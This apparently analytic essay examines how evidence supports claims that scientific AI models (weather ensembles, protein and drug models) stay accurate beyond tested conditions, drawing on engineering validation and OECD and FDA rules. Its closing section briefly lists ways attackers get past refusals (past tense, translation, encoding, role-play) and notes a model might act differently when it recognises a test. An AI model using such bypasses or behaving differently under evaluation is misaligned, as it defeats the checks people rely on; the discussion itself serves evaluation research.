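Good scores are evidence that a model has learned general laws only if a model that had not learned them would probably have scored worse. Suppose a forecaster thinks a weather model is equally likely to have learned general laws or only patterns that hold within its training range. If both kinds of model have a 95% chance of passing the standard test, a pass leaves the odds even. A test on a kind of storm withheld from training is more informative. If a model that has learned the laws has a 90% chance of passing it and a model that has learned only the patterns has a 10% chance, a pass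 raises the probability that the model has learned the laws from 50% to 90%.

Tests that withhold some kinds of cases from training have had mixed results. FourCastNet scored well on everyday weather but failed on the withheld cyclones, while OpenFold did fairly well on withheld protein folds. Networks seem to learn some general rules and miss others, and researchers needed special tests to find out which.

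### Restricting the use

Developers can make the second premise false by restricting the system to the kinds of case it has been scored on. For example, a laboratory could use AlphaFold 2 only for chains of up to 1,400 amino acids, the limit in the original test. The laboratory knows a chain's exact length from its sequence, so this rule is easy to follow and certain to remove that one difference from the scored cases.

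Most boundaries are harder to draw. The safety case must then also claim that the boundary excludes the cases on which the system fails. This claim can be wrong for the same reasons that detectors miss some unfamiliar inputs. Hanser, Barber and colleagues (2016), in *Applicability domain*, complained that chemists define their models' applicability domains in so many ways that comparing them is almost impossible. They proposed assessing confidence separately for the model, the prediction and the decision.

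In weather forecasting, the boundary may depend on an outcome nobody knows yet. A heat-warning service cannot promise to use a model only on days that will stay close to the old record. It could use the model only when the forecast stays close to that record, but a model that misses extreme heat will forecast an ordinary day, and the service will trust the forecast. The FourCastNet version that forecast Hurricane Lee as a weak storm would have passed such a check.

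Restricting use also excludes many of the cases where people most want help, such as new drug molecules and record storms. It can still be worthwhile, because a claim about a boundary is often easier to test than a claim about accuracy beyond it. Researchers can count how many known failures the boundary would have excluded.

### Extending the scores

The third premise concerns the scores that exist now, and researchers can collect more. Until October 2026, anyone who relied on an AI ensemble for record heat had to assume that its good results on ordinary days carried over. Wessel et al. and Van Velthoven et al. then scored several AI ensembles on the heat records of 2022, replacing that assumption with measurements for that year.

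Other claims remain unverified, for example that the results hold in other years, for heat far beyond the old records, and in a warmer climate. But extrapolating from the records of 2022 to those of 2023 is a smaller step than extrapolating from ordinary days to records, so the new scores strengthened the safety case.

The second premise is false when researchers draw a large random sample from the region of use and measure the right answers, because the scored regime then covers that region. Such sampling works as long as the region stays the same and contains no rare kind of case that the sample could miss. It cannot work for events that have never happened, or for proteins whose structures laboratories cannot determine.

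### Checking every output

If every output passes a complete check before anyone uses it, as with proofs in Lean, the remaining unverified claims are about the checker and the formal statement, not the AI system.

Few scientific outputs can be checked this thoroughly in time. Geometry tests reject a drug pose in which atoms overlap, but a pose can pass them all and still be in the wrong place.

People may also check every output they act on but none of the ones they reject. Suppose a drug company uses an AI system to choose 100 molecules out of 10,000 and tests all 100 in the laboratory. It will learn which of the 100 bind to the target, but not how many of the 9,900 rejected molecules would. To claim that it has not missed many good molecules, the company also has to test a sample of the rejected ones.

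### Induction and physics-based models

A critic could accept every premise and still call the conclusion trivial. Even a forecast for an ordinary day is unchecked until that day comes, so every forecast assumes that the future will resemble the past in some respect. If all empirical knowledge depends on unverified claims, it is no surprise that a safety case for AI does too.

The critic is right that no score removes the need for induction. But some of these claims have a much better track record than others. Each time meteorologists score another year of ordinary weather forecasts, they test whether errors in earlier years predicted errors in that one. Nobody has repeatedly tested whether errors on ordinary days predict errors in forecasting unprecedented heat. Many claims that a model's accuracy carries over to new kinds of cases have failed when researchers tested them, including claims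 about unfamiliar ligands and about cyclones stronger than any in the training data. Reviewers can use the argument to identify which claims need evidence.

Another objection is that physics-based models need transfer claims too, sometimes very ambitious ones. *Uncertainties in Predictions of Material Performance* (2012) notes that predictions of how materials age can require extrapolation by orders of magnitude beyond the data. Engineers cannot wait decades for a result, so they may heat a material to make it age faster and then convert the result to normal temperatures. They often use the Arrhenius law, which makes the rate of a chemical reaction proportional to

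e^(−E/RT)

where T is the absolute temperature, R is the gas constant and E, the activation energy, depends on the reaction. If E is 80 kilojoules per mole, the material ages about 264 times as fast at 80 °C as at 20 °C, so ten weeks in an oven represent about 51 years of use. If E is really 60, the factor is about 66, and the same test represents less than 13 years. The engineers therefore rely on a well-tested law, but also on a value for E and on the assumption that the same reaction causes the ageing at both temperatures.

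Users often have to choose between two systems that both need transfer claims, so it matters which system's claims have better support. The US National Academies list the degree of extrapolation and the degree to which a model is empirical among the considerations that affect validation. Other things being equal, a model that learned everything from data needs more evidence to support the same extrapolation than one that solves known equations. But the AI ensembles did better than the IFS ensemble on the heat records of 2022, which suggests that other things may not be equal.

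A comparison like this can justify replacing one system with another. It does not complete a safety case, because the better system may still not be safe enough. But if people must decide with or without a forecast, using neither system may be the most dangerous option.

### What can support a transfer claim

Several kinds of evidence can support a transfer claim. For systems that learned mainly from data, the results so far suggest this order, from strongest to weakest:

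1. Withholding experiments, like those on folds and cyclones, measure error beyond the training range directly. They support a claim about the system in use only if it behaves at the real boundary as the retrained copy did at the artificial one.
2. A known mechanism may govern both the old cases and the new ones. This is strong support if there is also evidence that the system's outputs follow the mechanism. The same physics governs the binding of every drug, but that is little help if a model places drugs by their similarity to known complexes.
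3. The system may have succeeded on nearby cases. The trend matters as well as the average. If the error stays level as cases become less familiar, the next small step is more plausible than if the error is already rising.
4. An independent method may give the same answer. Suppose two methods are each wrong 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, both are wrong only 4% of the time. If they always make the same errors, their agreement adds nothing, and the shared answer is still wrong 20% of the time. Models that learned from the same archive may be closer to the second situation.
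5. Physical constraints can rule out impossible outputs, such as overlapping atoms. They leave all the outputs that are possible but wrong.

The order can change from case to case. A well-tested physical law can be better support than any withholding experiment, and a long record on nearby cases may be better support than a weak experiment that withheld only a few cases close to the boundary.

### Validation and application domains in engineering

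Engineers who simulate aircraft or machines distinguish a simulation's validation domain, the conditions in which they have compared it with experiments, from its application domain, the conditions in which they will use it. These correspond to the scored regime and the region of use.

William Oberkampf, a consultant who helped develop the standard validation methods, explains in a 2023 interview with the engineering simulation association NAFEMS, *Simulation Predictions Within the Validation Domain*, that validating a model means measuring its accuracy under certain conditions. Validation, he says, "is not a statement of good, bad, or adequate". Accuracy can vary even within the validation domain, the range of conditions tested, because a model's simplifications hold better in some conditions than in others. Engineers may still trust the error estimate just outside that domain, but Oberkampf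 points out that "close" is hard to define when conditions differ in many ways at once. Further out, errors from the model's simplifications quickly become the main unknown, according to NAFEMS's *Predictions Outside the Validation Domain*.

*A comprehensive framework for verification, validation, and uncertainty quantification in scientific computing* (Roy and Oberkampf, 2011) gives engineers two options when the application domain is larger than the validation domain. They can run more experiments, or they can extrapolate the model's error and add it to the uncertainty of the prediction. Roy and Oberkampf write that engineers who extrapolate must "conceptually abandon the notion of assessment of model accuracy", because they have no measurements to assess it against.

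Their worked example, which uses invented measurements, is a wind tunnel for very fast air. The air cools as it expands, and the engineers want 95% confidence that it will stay at or above 80 kelvin, since colder air can condense and damage the equipment. The tunnel will run at a pressure of 20 megapascals, but the experiments cover only 7, 10 and 12. The method has four steps:

1. At each tested pressure, measure the mismatch between the simulated and observed temperatures. The results are 3.1, 2.89 and 2.8 kelvin.
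2. Fit a straight line to the three values. At 20 megapascals the line gives 2.30 kelvin.
3. Add a margin for the uncertainty of the line, which grows with distance from the data. For 95% confidence the margin is 0.97, so the total is 3.27 kelvin.
4. Widen the prediction by this amount in both directions, and by a further 0.86 kelvin for numerical error.

The added uncertainty can change the decision. The simulation predicts 85.3 kelvin if the air near the tunnel wall flows smoothly. The temperature of the incoming air varies from run to run, and allowing for that alone gives a 95% chance that the value stays above about 80.6 kelvin, which just meets the requirement. Subtracting the 3.27 and 0.86 kelvin lowers that limit to about 76.5 kelvin, which is below the requirement.

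The method quantifies the uncertainty from extrapolation, but the result depends on another transfer claim. The fitted line implies that the simulation is more accurate at 20 megapascals than at any pressure in the experiments. Three points cannot show whether the trend continues, especially as the flow near the wall may become turbulent at the higher pressure. Roy and Oberkampf include the effect of turbulence on the tunnel's effective width, but they still assume that the error follows a straight line. They also say that their framework does not cover measurements of a different quantity or a distantly related system.

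Weather researchers could extrapolate an AI model's error in a similar way, but they would have to avoid the bias from scoring only days that set records.

### Rules for chemicals and medicines

Regulators who use models to judge chemicals tend to limit which chemicals each model is used for. The models, called (Q)SARs, predict a property such as toxicity from a molecule's structure. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, agreed that a model proposed for regulatory use should come with a defined endpoint (the property it predicts), an unambiguous algorithm, a defined domain of applicability, suitable measures of its fit and predictive power, and a mechanistic interpretation if possible (OECD, 2004). The domain of applicability limits the claim that the model's performance transfers to new molecules, the measures of fit and predictive power supply the scores, and a mechanistic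 interpretation can give a reason to expect the model to work on new molecules.

A valid model can still give an invalid result, for example if someone applies it to a molecule outside its domain. OECD (2023) therefore added principles and checklists for individual predictions. The assessor has to confirm that the input is correct, that the substance is within the domain, that the prediction is reliable and that the outcome suits the purpose. These checks are unreliable if the domain is poorly defined.

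The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gives more weight to the consequences of a model being wrong. Its *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) is a draft guidance for companies that use AI to produce evidence about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. It adapts ideas from an engineering standard for physics-based models. A company has to show that a model is credible for its context of use, meaning the model's specific role and scope in answering a question.

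The amount of evidence needed depends on the model's risk, which combines its influence on the decision with the consequences of a wrong decision. In one example, a model has high influence because it alone decides which participants in a drug trial can go home after a dose instead of staying for 24 hours of monitoring. The consequences are also high because the drug can cause a life-threatening reaction. In another example, a model checks how full the vials of a medicine are. A mistake could lead to wrong doses, but the manufacturer also measures a sample of vials from each batch, which lowers the model's influence and makes the risk medium.

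Companies should also explain how the test data apply to the context of use, because a model may do worse on data unlike its training data. If the evidence is too weak for the risk, the guidance says the company can add other kinds of evidence so that less depends on the model, test the model more rigorously or give it more data, introduce controls, change the modelling approach, or narrow or abandon the use. Most of these remedies either make the transfer claim smaller or reduce the harm if it is false.

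The guidance does not cover drug discovery, so it would not apply to a chemist who uses AlphaFold 3 to design a molecule. This limit is sensible because the molecule still has to pass laboratory and clinical tests. FDA's *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development* page still describes the guidance as a draft, although the agency and its European counterpart issued ten broad principles for AI in drug development in January 2026 (FDA, 2026). Bilodeau (2026), in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?*, reports that the departures of the commissioner, Marty Makary, and the chief AI officer have made it uncertain how quickly the agency's plans for AI will proceed.

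### A heat-warning service

Suppose a city's health department wants to use WeatherNext 2, Google DeepMind's AI ensemble, to decide three days ahead whether to open cooling centres. The department will open them when the ensemble gives a high enough probability that the temperature will pass the city's record for the month. A safety case for this use would need at least the claims in this table.

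| Claim | Status | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Over all land in 2022, the probabilities matched how often heat records fell | Scored | The probabilities added up to within about 6% of the number of records |
| They also match in this city and season | Partly scored | The model beat the IFS ensemble in every region, but errors in different places and seasons could cancel in the total |
| A forecast for a grid cell is a good guide to temperatures in the city | Partly scored | The model beat the IFS ensemble at weather stations, but about half the station records were hotter than every member |
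| The probabilities are reliable for heat far beyond the old record | Partly scored | Only 28 cases, on a coarse grid |
| They are reliable in other years | Unscored | The studies of heat records cover AI ensembles only for 2022 |
| They will stay reliable in a warmer climate than any in the training data | Unscored | No measurements exist yet |
| Updated versions of the model are as reliable as the one tested | Unscored until someone repeats the test | The department could require a new test before each update |
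| Heat above the old record harms people, and the cooling centres reduce the harm | Unscored by any weather comparison | Health records and studies of earlier warnings could supply evidence |

The department could try to score the second claim on its own, but one city has too few record-breaking heatwaves. If it has two independent ones a year, collecting 300 would take 150 years. The department could pool its results with those of other cities, but it would then have to claim that the model's errors are similar in all of them.

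An error in one of these claims can change what the department should do. Suppose opening the centres costs $1 million and prevents $10 million of harm if extreme heat arrives. Opening them is then worthwhile when the probability of such heat is above 10%. In the 2022 data, WeatherNext 2's probabilities for the most extreme heat added up to about two-thirds of the number of cases that occurred. If its probabilities are too low by the same proportion in this city, the actual probability is about 10.5% when the forecast is 7%, and a department that waited for a forecast of 10% would wrongly keep the centres closed.

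With only 28 cases from a few heatwaves, the department cannot work out the right correction precisely. It could open the centres at a forecast of 5% and accept more false alarms. It could also reduce the model's influence, in the FDA's sense, by letting a forecaster open the centres when the IFS ensemble or local observations indicate dangerous heat. This protects people if one model misses a heatwave that another source detects, but not if they all miss it.

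The safety case could be good enough to start the service even if some claims remain unsettled. Forecasts of heat slightly above the old record have the best support, and the department can score the forecasts each summer. The claim about a much warmer climate matters less for a service reviewed every year than for one meant to run unchanged for decades. The retraining experiment that Wessel and colleagues recommend would provide the most useful new evidence about heat far beyond the record.

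### Safety cases for general-purpose AI

Developers of general-purpose AI models also use scores on a model's outputs as evidence of safety, such as the share of harmful requests it refuses. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) separates two claims that such a score might support. A model has behavioural safety if it refuses particular wordings of a harmful request, and structural safety if it avoids the harm however someone words the request. Attackers have got past refusals by putting requests in the past tense, translating or encoding them, or presenting them as role-play, so a model can have behavioural safety without structural safety.

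According to the paper, a benchmark score is evidence of structural safety only as far as it generalises to equivalent wordings and new kinds of attack. The paper recommends that developers report how consistently a model responds to different wordings, and how much more often new attacks succeed than known ones. The second figure directly measures a transfer gap, much as a withholding experiment does.

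The paper also calculates how many tests different claims require. Shifting belief towards safety by a factor of two takes 138 tests in the easiest case it lists and 138,629 in the hardest. It concludes that a laboratory using AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, may be able to claim a tenfold shift for a category with a base rate of one percent. The paper calls this stronger than any claim developers now make in the reports published with their models. But for someone who began with even odds, a tenfold shift would still leave at least a 5% chance that the model is unsafe.

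The kind of output matters as well. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) argues against judging AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with tools) by their questionnaire answers. A model's answer about what it would do is a different output from what it does with tools, so a score for its answers supports a claim about its actions only if the two are correlated.

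Some transfer claims are harder to support for these systems than for weather models. Attackers look for requests on which a model fails, so the cases in use can shift towards its weaknesses, whereas a forecaster's errors don't affect where or when heatwaves occur. A general-purpose model might also behave differently if it can distinguish a test from real use, so even a high score on realistic requests could be misleading. But new test cases are much easier to obtain for these systems. A developer can try thousands of reworded requests in a day, while a meteorologist has to wait for the next record heatwave.
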